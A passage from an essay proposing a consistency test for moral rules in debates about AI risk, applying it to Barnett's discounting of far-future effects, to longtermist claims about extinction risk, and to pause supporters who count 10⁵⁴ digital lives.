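4. Ask for equally good evidence of benefits and harms, or give a reason for treating them differently.
5. If the rule gives an unacceptable result, either accept it or change the rule in every case.

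A rule can pass the test and still be wrong, since someone who ignored future people in every decision would pass. But the test does help locate disagreements. For example, Barnett's first rule is that people should give little weight to effects over billions of years because nobody can predict them. This rule fails at the second step because he accepts the long-term argument for deflecting asteroids. He can change the rule to count only lasting and predictable effects, but then he has to show that safety research during a delay would have no such effects, which is a question about AI.

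A longtermist who says that any cut in extinction risk outweighs ordinary benefits fails at the same step, unless she is willing to start the war that kills 10 million people. She can pass it by adding an exception for serious moral constraints, provided she applies that exception to AI policy too. A supporter of a pause who counts 10⁵⁴ digital lives when describing what humanity could lose, but assumes that the AIs replacing us would feel nothing, fails at the third step. If the supporter counted 10¹⁶ human lives instead, the argument would pass that step, but the supporter would still have to show that a pause makes a takeover less likely.
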